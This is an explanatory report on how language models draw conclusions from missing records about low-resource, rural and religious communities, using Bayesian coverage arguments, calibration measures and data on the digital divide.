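# Uneven online documentation of viewpoints and what language models infer from missing evidence

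## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn from large collections of text and write answers to questions. People ask them about the beliefs and customs of communities that have put little on the web, such as speakers of small languages, rural people, some religious groups, and peoples who pass on knowledge by word of mouth. Many of these communities speak a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech available for training models. A model that finds nothing about one of their customs may answer that the custom does not exist, or that there is no evidence of it. This is an *absence claim*, a statement based only on the lack of a record that something does not exist, did not happen or has no evidence. Whether an absence claim is sound depends on how likely a record was in the first place. Many are sound, but for some communities a record was never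 very likely.

Later sections reuse the following invented example. A user asks a chatbot whether a hill-farming community, whose language has no standard spelling, has a custom of resting its fields every seventh year. The model finds nothing and answers, "There is no evidence of such a custom." But the farmers have rested their fields this way for as long as anyone there remembers. If the user works for an irrigation scheme and budgets for seven harvests in seven years, the mistake will probably harm the farmers most.

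### Three questions in one answer

The user could take that sentence as an answer to any of these questions:

- Does anyone keep the practice (or, for a belief, hold the view)?
- Does the practice work (or is the view true)?
- What do the available documents contain about it?

When a practice is thinly documented, a language model asked whether anyone keeps it is most likely to err by answering no. It can also wrongly answer yes, because the few documents that exist may be outdated or written by outsiders. If the only text about a group of hill farmers is a colonial officer's diary, for example, a model may report a custom that lapsed a century ago as current. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes how languages such as Swahili and Burmese have too little data, and how the data that exist represent the language and its society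 badly.

Even a perfect description of the custom would not settle whether the practice works. *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay about knowledge missing from the internet, describes SEVA, an Indian non-profit that has gone from village to village and documented more than 8,600 local farming and animal-keeping practices. SEVA lacks trials of these practices. Universities see little incentive to run trials, and funders hold back because nobody has run any. A reader could wrongly conclude from the lack of trials that the practices have no effect.

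The same essay describes a farm-advice chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. A senior leader of the chatbot acknowledged that it leaves out local practices that might be effective because the research literature does not document them. There are reasons for this policy, since bad advice can ruin a harvest and recognised sources help the operator defend its advice when it goes wrong. However, the chatbot can decline to recommend a seventh-year rest without denying that some farmers take one.

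A search can directly answer only the question about documents, and only if the answer states its *scope*, meaning the people, places, times or documents it covers. "I searched English-language web pages for three spellings and found nothing" can be true whether or not the farmers rest their fields. But users may have a wider set of documents in mind. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "base knowledge" for the information that people expect a system's output to reflect. A summary isn't at fault for omitting a person's nationality if the original article never gave it. Users of a general question-answering system, however, may expect it to draw on knowledge written in other languages even if its developers trained it only on English. The user in the example wanted to know about farmers, but the answer described only documents, in wording that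 seemed to describe the farmers.

### How a model comes by its answers

*Training* begins with text, much of it collected by crawlers, which are programs that follow links across the web and copy the pages they reach. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers call this stage pretraining. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic issued for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public repository of web pages), the company's own crawler, licensed datasets and some physical texts. The entry for audio is "Not applicable", although speech-to-text programs supplied some of the synthetic text. A recorded conversation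 with a hill farmer could therefore enter this training set only after a person or program had transcribed it.

Pretraining produces numerical weights, not a catalogue of the documents. Ideas that appear often and in many contexts affect these weights more than ideas that appear once. When a model answers from memory that "there is no evidence", the statement reads like the result of a search, but it is closer to a guess about what a search would find, because the model has not looked through any documents.

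During post-training, a later stage, developers adjust the model towards answers that people or automated graders prefer. In its system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions paid workers who select preferred answers and acknowledges that the model's output quality varies by language. Preference training can shape how a model words an empty result, but it is hard to see how graders could reliably correct the seventh-year answer. A grader who has never heard of the community cannot tell a right denial from a wrong one, and if she checks the web, she will find the same evidence the model had.

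*Retrieval* means looking up documents, often by web search, when answering a question, so that the model has real sources to report on. In *PhantomBench*, a test built from made-up terms, Jung and Gonen (2026) noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to describe things that do not exist, probably because the search returns no matches. They also cautioned that searches outside English may return too few matches for things that do exist. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how the language of a question changes whom models credit, found an advantage for people when the question was in their own language. It suggests that communities whose languages barely appear online would probably gain little from this, but that is an inference, because the study did not measure the languages in the training text.

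### Coverage

*Coverage* is the probability that a source would contain a findable record of a thing if the thing were real. In a 2022 op-ed, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Goldberg discussed an everyday form of reasoning that depends on coverage, which he called the "no news shortcut". Anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely conclude that it is standing. The same reasoning works badly for conditions in the local prison, which the reader's newspaper may never report. Goldberg wrote that people who use the shortcut assume that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them, and that the reader would come across the reports.

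Coverage measures how likely it is that someone who relies on a source would have heard about something by now if it were true. It depends on both the source and the kind of fact, since one newspaper can be excellent on baseball and poor on policing. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a philosophy paper that builds on Goldberg's work, imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s. Jim overhears a co-worker describe how the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the story because he assumes the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In this case the stops are real, and racial injustice is the reason he had not heard of them before. Jim reasons in the same way as someone who trusts the sports pages to report a stadium move, but he is wrong about how well his newspaper covers policing.

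The word "findable" in the definition also matters. To decide which of their terms did not exist, Jung and Gonen searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents for exact matches, ignoring capitalization, and treated any term with no matches as non-existent. Such terms are strictly *unattested*, which means only that a given collection does not contain them. The shortcut is reasonable for technical terms and named events, because people tend to write such things down somewhere, and a web search the researchers ran as a check flagged only 4.6% as existing. The same method is unreliable for the hill farmers, because their word for the resting year might appear in the collection in four spellings, all different from the one the searcher typed.

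Coverage of the Eiffel Tower on the web is close to 1. Coverage of the seventh-year custom might be 0.05, in which case the user could infer almost nothing from silence. The next section gives the formula for converting coverage into a degree of belief.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If a model makes 100 absence claims with 90% confidence in each, and 90 are true, it is well calibrated on that set. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference between average stated confidence and the share of correct answers the calibration gap. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower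 scores are better. The overconfident model scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Had it stated 60% confidence each time, the same claims would have scored 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Real gaps can be larger. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematics problems, all in geometric analysis, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but its actual success rate was 0.103. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since a model that picks the problems it rates highest will pick many that it overrates.

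When a question is visibly unanswerable, models can err in the other direction and state too little confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked, among other things, for the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. On questions like that, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they picked the correct answer far more than a quarter of the time. The seventh-year question looks like an ordinary question about farming, so models have no obvious reason to be that cautious about it.

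An average can also hide poor calibration on thinly documented places. Suppose that of the 100 claims at 90% confidence, 80 concern well-documented places and 78 of those are true, while 20 concern thinly documented places and 12 of those are true. In total, 90 of the 100 claims are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average, but only 60% of its claims about thinly documented places are true.

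### Where a record can drop out

Between the farmers' fields and the model's answer, a record of the custom can disappear at six steps:

1. Nobody writes the custom down. Aeon has a real case of this: an architect in India missed the chance to learn how to make a type of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died.
2. Somebody writes it down, but nobody puts the writing online. A schoolteacher's notebook stays in a cupboard.
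3. The page is online, but no crawler copies it, perhaps because it sits behind a login.
4. A crawler copies the page, but a *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages enter a training set, discards it. Unfamiliar spelling may look like garbled text.
5. The model does not recall the page from training, and a search at the time of the question does not retrieve it.
6. The model recalls or retrieves the record and does not mention it in the answer.

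The next section works out when a missing record justifies a "no". The report then examines whether models mistake an incomplete source for a complete one, which Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *When Absence Is Evidence*, and how a model could report an empty result.

Historians have long had a similar list. In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, Trouillot (2015) placed the silences of history at four moments: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the later judgement of what was significant. He treated these moments as conceptual tools that overlap in practice, and the six steps should be read the same way. For instance, a page that a training filter discards may still turn up in a web search. Trouillot also insisted that silences of different origin need different remedies. Scanning would help with the schoolteacher's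 notebook, for example, but not with a custom that nobody wrote down.

Modest losses add up quickly. In another invented example, if eight records in ten survive each step, about 26 in 100 survive all six; if half survive each step, fewer than 2 in 100 do. A custom with hundreds of records can lose this many and still be documented, but a custom's only record usually won't survive. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a similar build-up for learners who speak Bengali, a very widely spoken language: little presence on the web, little training text, an extra cost when models split Bengali words into tokens, and poor internet connections. According to the paper, the situation is likely to be considerably worse for smaller languages.

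The user cannot see which step failed, because the empty answer looks the same in every case. Putting the question to several models helps a little. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) reports such a comparison for peoples who live on both sides of a national border, among them the Lahu, the Jingpo (or Kachin) and the De'ang. Both main models failed three questions in both English and Chinese. Three further models also failed the question about the Lahu every time, but failed the other two only occasionally. Three questions are a tiny sample, but for at least two of them the main models' failures did not reflect a gap in the written record, which contained something they had not produced.

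## When a missing record counts as evidence against a claim

An *argument from silence* is an inference from the lack of a record to the conclusion that something did not exist or happen. "Fallacy" is too strong a word for a close relative, the argument from ignorance, though logic textbooks list it as one and a model that denies the hill farmers' seventh-year rest appears to be making such an argument. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that some arguments of this form are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. How weak they are depends on two numbers, which Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines.

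### The rule

Let p be the *prior*, the probability before anyone searches that the farmers keep the seventh-year rest. Let d be the source's coverage of customs like this one. Assume for now that nobody records customs that don't exist.

A search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the custom is real and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no such custom, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the custom is real after an empty search is the first of these divided by their sum:

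p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose people ask about 1,000 customs, of which 500 are real, and coverage is 0.7. Searches find records of 350 real customs and miss the other 150. They also find nothing on the 500 customs that don't exist. Of the 650 empty searches, 150, or 23%, are for real customs.

An empty search multiplies the odds that the custom is real by 1 − d, so it always lowers the probability if d is above zero (unless the prior was already 0 or 1). The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as stated, but it is still good advice when coverage is poor, because the drop is then tiny. For small d, the drop is about d × p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter of d. With coverage of 0.03, an empty search lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, whatever the prior.

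If two living species descend gradually from a common ancestor, for example, intermediate animals must once have existed, so failing to find their fossils is evidence against common descent. This evidence is very weak because few animals fossilise and people have dug up only a small part of the rock.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, defines evidence of absence as missing evidence that one expected to find. This definition works for strong conclusions, but it sets no threshold for when a record counts as "expected". In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that a view based on high expectation cannot explain why scientists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had no great hope of finding any. Brewer proposes instead that such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating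 auxiliary hypotheses related to the main one.

The formula partly answers this objection, because the absence of a slightly expected record counts slightly against a claim. Brewer's proposal is still useful for the hill farmers. An empty search is weak evidence about their fields, but it is a decent reason to find out whether anyone has ever surveyed the valley. A chatbot that answers "no" gives its user a reason to disbelieve the claim rather than a reason to investigate it.

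### Two worked cases

Coverage is easier to estimate from the steps at which a record can drop out than to guess directly. For a model that answers from memory, a record has to survive the first five of the six steps listed earlier, so coverage is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the record survived the earlier steps. The quality filter's probability, for example, should be its pass rate for pages like this one, in this language and spelling, rather than for the web as a whole.

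The table compares the seventh-year rest with a national rail strike in a rich country with a busy press. All the numbers are illustrative, and both cases start from a prior of 0.5.

| | Seventh-year rest | National rail strike |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody writes it down | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Somebody puts it online | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| A crawler copies it | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The filter keeps it | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The model recalls it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
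| Coverage (d) | about 0.03 | about 0.71 |
| Probability after an empty result | about 0.49 | about 0.23 |

For the hill farmers, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A model that answers "no" on this basis commits *over-closure*, which means answering "no" when the source is too incomplete to justify it. The opposite mistake, *under-closure*, is answering "unknown" when the source is complete enough to justify a "no". An example is answering "unknown" when asked whether the Eiffel Tower has collapsed.

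The empty result is evidence against the rail strike, but it still leaves a probability of 0.23 that the strike took place. Although the model has lost only a little at each step, the losses add up. Lowering the probability from 0.5 to below 0.05 would require coverage above about 0.947, or a success rate of roughly 99% at each of the five steps. Famous facts reach that level because many people record them. If each record had only a 30% chance of getting through, twenty records that succeed or fail independently would still give coverage above 99.9%.

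Coverage also can't exceed the success rate of the worst step. If people write down only three in ten customs of this kind, then a perfect crawler, a perfect filter and a perfect memory would still leave d at 0.3, and an empty result would lower the probability only to 0.41. Better models can miss fewer of the existing records, but finding no record of a custom in this community will remain weak evidence against it until more of the community's customs are written down.

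A user who sees only the answer should be less sure that a missing record counts against a claim, because the model may recall a record and not mention it. If the model mentions what it recalls 80% of the time, the user's coverage for the rail strike is about 0.57, and the probability after an empty answer is 0.30.

### The same mistake in medicine

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a clinical trial finds no significant difference between treatments. The trial's *power* is its chance of giving a statistically significant result if the treatments really differ by a stated amount. Power affects how strongly a nonsignificant result counts against such a difference, just as a source's coverage affects how strongly a missing record counts against a claim. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" because it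 found no significant difference. They cited a review by Freiman and colleagues of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30% of the trials had enough patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness between treatments.

One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy (injections that seal the vein). The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

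Such a result is even weaker evidence than the formula suggests. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of trials will find a significant difference between treatments that do not differ. With 5% power, the octreotide trial was about 95% likely to find nothing significant whether or not the difference was real, so its null result was not evidence either way.

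Sources can also record customs that never existed, because a traveller misunderstood a ceremony or a missionary repeated a rumour. If d is the chance that a source records the custom when it exists, and f is the chance that it does so when the custom doesn't exist, an empty search multiplies the odds that the custom exists by (1 − d) / (1 − f). The empty search therefore counts against the custom only if d is larger than f. For a lurid custom that outsiders enjoy attributing to their neighbours, f could be 0.05 while d is 0.03, and an empty search would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.505. That change is too small to rely on, but for some customs of some peoples, it is unclear whether an empty search counts for or against the custom.

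Trials have a big advantage over web searches because statisticians can calculate a trial's power before they enrol a patient. People don't normally do a comparable calculation before asking a chatbot about hill farmers, and d is itself hard to estimate.

### Ten searches of one index

A user who distrusts one empty search will probably try again with other words, and after ten failures may feel fairly sure that no record exists. The extra searches help only if they reach sources the earlier ones missed.

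In another medical example, pooling repeated trials helped because each trial brought new patients. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five trials found a significant effect, so a simple count of results would have favored the conclusion that the treatment didn't work, and doctors were slow to appreciate it. The pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

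Searching one index ten times covers the same documents each time. In the first worked case, the chance that a record reaches the model's training text is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.06. Suppose an index holds the same pages as that text, and each search has an even chance of finding a record that is there. Ten searches would almost certainly find any record in the index, so coverage rises from about 0.03 with one search to about 0.06 with ten, and further searches barely raise it. If the ten searches find nothing, the probability that the custom is real is 0.48, and it is still 0.48 after a hundred.

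Someone who mistook the searches for independent tests would multiply the odds by 0.97 each time. After a hundred searches, they would put the probability at about 0.04 and feel justified in confidently answering "no". Even the figure of 0.48 gives the searches too much weight, because it assumes that one failed search doesn't make the next more likely to fail. If all the searches use a spelling that the farmers don't use, none of them is useful.

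*The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a blog post on whether early Christian silence counts against the story of Jesus's empty tomb, discusses a criterion from the writer Peter Kirby. Any single author might have had a reason to leave an event out, but it would be a strange coincidence if every one of them did. The post treats each source's silence as a separate item of evidence, which is sound as long as each silence is weighed in light of the others. If the second writer worked from the first one's book, and the first had left the event out, the second was almost certain to leave it out too, so his silence adds almost no evidence. Several chatbots trained on overlapping crawls of the web are in much the same position as writers who copied from one book.

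Checking a different kind of source helps more than running another search. A district land survey, a recording in a university archive or a phone call to the village can provide information missing from the index, because these sources do not depend on the steps by which a record gets indexed.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

The formula uses d, but people who reason from silence rarely have a figure for it. They have a feeling that they would have heard. Sanford Goldberg, whose "no news shortcut" came up earlier, used that thought as the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists Goldberg's five conditions under which the thought can give someone knowledge. Two are familiar from the shortcut, namely that the source reliably publishes facts of this kind and that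 the person would come across its reports. The others are that such a source exists, that it has had time to find out and report (the interval condition), and that the person has come across no report (the silence condition).

Silence is the observation itself, and the other four conditions make d high. Three of them correspond roughly to the steps in the worked cases. The fourth, the interval condition, adds timing, which those steps left out. A model's training text stops at some date, so if the farmers took up their custom after that date, the model's coverage of it is zero, however well the web documents them.

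If a source is good enough, the lack of a record supporting a claim can justify disbelieving the claim. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, consider a source so good that, for a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on it has evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. They show that when this person lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack is itself enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false.

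This is correct for the source described, but "a high proportion of claims" is an average. A newspaper can cover most of what its readers wonder about and still report little about the local prison. The prior probability of the claim also matters. If a claim had a 0.95 probability of being true before the search and coverage is 0.95, finding no record lowers that probability to 0.49, which is no basis for disbelief.

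People also typically overestimate how likely they are to have heard about something. In the Illinois Times op-ed on the no news shortcut, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, because he thought he would have heard. But a slow decline gives editors no particular day to run the story. A custom of resting fields every seventh year has the same problem, and the people who keep it may find it too ordinary to write down. A researcher who has spent a month looking for the custom finds it hard to imagine a visitor seeing the bare fields and not asking about them, but the visitor could have come for an unrelated reason, such as counting sheep.

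Historians have collected many silences of this sort. Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence* reproduces a passage by Isaac Taylor pointing out that no ancient writer mentions certain important facts that inscriptions, coins or buildings establish beyond question. Taylor's examples prove that the coverage of ancient historians was below 1, but not how far below, because he picked silences that had turned out to be misleading. An estimate of coverage would have to start from a list of facts known from coins and buildings and count how many the historians mention.

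Taylor also held that nobody is justified in rejecting a witness merely because no other source confirms the account. Suppose that one farmer tells the user about the seventh-year rest, and that her word raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.9. If a search then finds nothing, the probability stays at about 0.90 when the source's coverage is 0.03 and falls to 0.72 when coverage is 0.71. Only a very complete source would make her account improbable. With coverage of 0.95, the probability falls to 0.31. Taylor's rule therefore holds for thinly documented matters, but he was wrong if he meant it to apply everywhere. Goldberg's op-ed describes a modern example of the mistake Taylor warned against, in which a devoted Fox News viewer dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he has not seen them on Fox.

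### Russell's teapot

If low coverage keeps a missing record from counting against the hill farmers' custom, the same reasoning may seem to protect any claim that nobody could have recorded. Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. No search could find the teapot, so d is zero and failing to see it is no evidence against the claim.

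When coverage is low, an empty search barely lowers a claim's probability, but the low coverage does nothing to raise it either. Suppose a claim starts at p = 0.02 and, if it were true, a search would have a 0.03 chance of finding a record of it. An empty search then lowers the probability to 0.0194. The same reasoning applies to Russell's teapot, a hypothetical teapot orbiting the Sun that is too small for telescopes to spot. Its prior is far lower than 0.02, because teapots reach space only if somebody launches them, and nobody has any reason to. People are right to deny the teapot because of what they know about teapots and rockets, and the failure of telescopes to spot it adds almost nothing.

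Resting land, by contrast, is an ordinary farming practice, and Jewish law prescribes a rest every seventh year for fields in the Land of Israel. The same rule applies to the hill farmers' custom and the teapot, but it gives different answers because the custom has a higher prior probability.

The formula also limits how much a believer can gain by explaining away a missing record. Suppose that coverage for openly kept customs is 0.7 and a search finds nothing. The believer replies that the farmers keep the custom secret. Coverage for a secret custom is zero, but a secret custom is a more specific claim than a custom, and so less probable. Say that the prior of 0.5 divides into 0.45 for an open custom and 0.05 for a secret one. After the empty search, the probability of an open custom falls to about 0.20. The probability of a secret one rises slightly, to about 0.07, because the probability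 lost by the open custom is shared among the remaining possibilities. The total probability of the custom is therefore about 0.27, down from 0.5. The empty search doesn't count against a secret custom, but the probability of one is still only about 7%.

What to do about a claim depends on the stakes as well as the probability that it's true. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable not to adopt a new treatment without positive evidence that it works, but they doubted that the same standard justifies inaction when public health is at stake. The irrigation planner faces a similar decision, because a wrong budget could seriously harm the farmers, whereas a wrong belief about the teapot would harm nobody. If the probability of a seventh-year rest is 0.49, the planner should ask the farmers before signing anything, and a phone call would be worthwhile even at 0.1.

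### Where the prior comes from

In the hill farmers' case, the answer was 0.49 almost entirely because the prior was 0.5. When coverage is low, the choice of prior effectively determines the answer.

A prior of 0.5 is convenient for an example, but it isn't neutral. One could just as reasonably ask whether the farmers rest their fields every second year, every third, and so on up to every tenth. Giving each of these nine cycles a probability of 0.5 makes the total 4.5, but it can't exceed 1 because a field can follow only one cycle.

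A better method is to look at comparable communities and see how many have such a custom, but that count also comes from records and will be too low if some customs went unrecorded. Suppose that the literature on 100 hill communities mentions a seventh-year rest in 10 of them, and that coverage across these communities is 0.4. The true number is then probably nearer 25. A researcher who takes 0.10 as the prior for the next community, searches with the same coverage and finds nothing will arrive at 0.06, having counted the missing records twice, once in the prior and once in the search. With a prior of 0.25, the same search gives 0.17.

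The error is larger for communities with hardly any records. With coverage of 0.03, the researcher who started from 0.10 ends at 0.10, and the one who started from 0.25 ends at 0.24. The search barely changes either estimate, so the documentary bias in the prior remains in the answer. Dividing the recorded share by coverage corrects this only if the coverage figure is right. If coverage of the 100 communities was really 0.2, the true number was about 50.

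Records can also distort a prior by what they contain. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* imagines Thomas, a white Philadelphian of the 18th century, who hears that settlers have attacked a Native American village. He dismisses the story because he thinks the *Pennsylvania Gazette* would have reported it. He is right that the attack did not happen, but he would have reached the same conclusion if it had. Newspapers of the time, including the *Gazette*, seldom reported violence by Europeans and were full of false or exaggerated stories about Native American savagery. Thomas presumably got his sense of how settlers usually behaved from the same newspaper. If so, its coverage distorted his prior, and its silence about the attack was also poor evidence.

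A language model may well be in Thomas's position. It has no explicit prior for a farming custom, only a trained tendency to say yes or no, and it learned what farmers generally do from text that covers only the farmers somebody wrote about. If that text under-represents customs like the seventh-year rest, the model will start out too inclined to say no and then count its failure to recall a record as further evidence against the custom. This conclusion follows from how training works and is not a measured result. A model can therefore be right about a particular community, as Thomas was about the village, by a method that would have given the same answer whether or not the community had the custom.

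One practical check is to run the formula with several priors. If two people start at 0.2 and 0.8 and coverage is 0.03, an empty search leaves them at about 0.20 and 0.80, and they will have to settle their disagreement another way, most simply by asking a farmer. If coverage is 0.95, they end at about 0.01 and 0.17, and both think the custom unlikely.

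## Who writes things down and who publishes them online

The hill farmer example assumed, for illustration, that somebody writes down three in ten customs of this kind and that half of those accounts reach the web. The real proportions vary widely between communities, and so do the reasons for them. For instance, cheaper mobile data would help farmers who can't afford to go online, but not a congregation whose elders want its members to stay offline.

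### Languages with little writing

Speakers of an unwritten language can document a custom only by recording it or by writing in another language. The 2021 edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,139 living languages and cites evidence of a developed writing system for 4,065 of them. It describes the other 3,074 as probably unwritten. This is an argument from silence, since some of these languages may have an alphabet that the editors never heard about. The figure of 4,065 can also mislead, because a language may have an alphabet that hardly anyone uses.

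In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared the strength of 7,613 languages offline with their presence online. Their measure of offline strength, "vitality", combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard scale of how securely each generation passes the language on. Their measure of online presence, "digitality", draws on a web crawl from November 2023, Wikipedia, a large repository of AI models and datasets, and a catalogue of language archives. They sorted the languages into four groups by whether each score was above or below the median. The shares of languages in the four groups are approximate and add up to 102%.

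| | High digitality | Low digitality |
|---|---|---|
| High vitality | Strongholds, 33% | Invisible Giants, 27% |
| Low vitality | Digital Echoes, 6% | Fading Voices, 36% |

The name "Invisible Giants" is an exaggeration. Khanna and Li describe these roughly 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers, but Ethnologue has counted only about 400 languages with at least one million. A language needs only above-median vitality to qualify, and the median language has fewer than 10,000 speakers. Most of the group must therefore be small or medium-sized languages that children still learn at home.

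The web scores may also miss some languages that were present in the crawl. Khanna and Li identified languages with two automatic classifiers, fastText and CLD3. The standard fastText model recognises 176 languages and CLD3 only about a hundred. Unless the researchers used a version that covers many more, the classifiers would have labelled a page in one of the other 7,000 or so languages as a better-known language or left it unidentified.

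The broad pattern probably still holds, because it also appears among languages that the classifiers do recognise. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence. Khanna and Li attribute such gaps to hierarchies that began under colonial rule. Their data come from one point in time and can't separate that history from present-day wealth, which also differs between Europe and most formerly colonised countries. For Javanese, schooling is a more direct explanation. Children in Java learn to read and write mainly in Indonesian, the national language, so a Javanese custom may be well described in Indonesian and hardly at all in Javanese. A searcher who finds a low score for a language therefore has reason to try the language its speakers write in before concluding anything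 about them.

Khanna and Li acknowledge that private writing is another gap. The hill farmers might discuss the resting year every week in a group chat, each with their own spelling, and none of it would reach a public page. For Digital Echoes, a model may instead describe a dead custom as living, because clergy, scholars and enthusiasts can keep producing plenty of text in a language that few people still speak at home.

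### Rural places

Rural people may speak a language with millions of web pages and still appear on few of them. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 82% of urban residents and 63% of rural residents worldwide use the internet. The gap is much wider in Africa, where the 2025 figures were 55% and 21%, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) reports that only 14% of rural people across low-income countries were online that year.

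Many more people use the internet than publish on it. Suppose that one internet user in a hundred writes a public page about local life. A village of 700 people in a low-income country would then have about 100 users and one writer. A village the same size with nine in ten people online would have about six writers. If the first village's only writer covers only football, nobody there describes its farming customs online.

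Most people who are offline now live within range of a mobile network. ITU estimates that at least a 3G network covers 97% of the world's population. But in the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target, and in low-income countries only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

Some of the rapid rural catch-up these reports suggest comes from ITU revising its past estimates. In *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024), ITU put rural use at only 48%. That year it described the ratio of urban to rural use as stuck at 1.7 for four years, but a year later it described a slow fall over four years from 1.6 to 1.5.

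Pages about rural places can give a false impression of good coverage. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson et al., 2016) compared urban and rural content in the United States and China on Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. Rural content was of lower quality, came less often from people who focused on the local area, and came more often from automated programs. The study is ten years old and covers two countries, so its figures shouldn't be applied to the hill farmers today. But a program can still create an article for every village in a census table, giving its population and altitude without describing what anyone does there. A model trained on an article about each village might treat the valley as well documented.

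Local newspapers used to fill some of this gap, at least in rich countries. In its 2025 survey, Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 213 US counties without any local news source, many of them rural and poor. How much a missing report reveals about a county therefore depends on the period. If a county's weekly paper ran from 1910 to 2015 and has been scanned, the lack of any report of a barn-raising custom is fair evidence that the custom did not exist there in 1950, but almost no evidence about 2020.

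### Religious groups

Religious groups include some of the web's most prolific publishers and some of its most reluctant. Jehovah's Witnesses publish online in more than 1,000 languages, including many in which little other text exists. In some of those languages, a searcher may find more about the Witnesses' doctrine than about what the speakers' grandparents believed.

The Old Order Amish, who number around 400,000 in North America, mostly keep the internet out of their homes, but they write a great deal. *The Budget*, a weekly founded in Ohio in 1890, prints letters from Amish and Mennonite correspondents about weather, visits, births and accidents. An Amish custom is therefore likely to be written down but unlikely to appear online, whereas the hill farmers' custom may never be written down at all.

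Many Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) communities resemble the Amish in this respect. They have a vast printed literature on religious practice, but many of their rabbis forbid unfiltered internet use. In 2012 tens of thousands of Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium for a rally about the internet's dangers. Many Haredim go online anyway, so a web search will find something. But journalists and people who have left the communities write a good share of what is public in English, and they tend to write about conflict, so they may well leave out household customs that nobody objects to.

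Other groups restrict their teachings to initiates. The Druze, a religious community of roughly a million people mainly in Syria, Lebanon and Israel, let only initiated members read their scriptures. But manuscripts reached European libraries centuries ago, and scholars have published from them. A language model may therefore be able to discuss texts that most Druze have never read, but have little information about how an ordinary Druze family marks a death.

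Even within one group, official doctrine is usually far better documented than what people do at home. A model's accurate answers about a church's creed are therefore no reason to trust it when it says that the church's members don't bless their tools at New Year.

### Plant knowledge held in one language

In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) tried to measure how much knowledge of medicinal plants would disappear if the communities with the fewest records stopped passing it on. They used published records from North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, covering 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages. They found 12,495 "medicinal services", each pairing one plant with one kind of medical use, such as a particular fig for digestive complaints, and counted the languages in which each one appeared.

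More than 75% of the medicinal uses appeared in only one language. Many of the languages were threatened, though most of the plants were not. Threatened languages held over 86% of the unique knowledge in North America and northwest Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea. Going by these figures, a medicinal use is more likely to be lost because children switch to another language than because the plant dies out.

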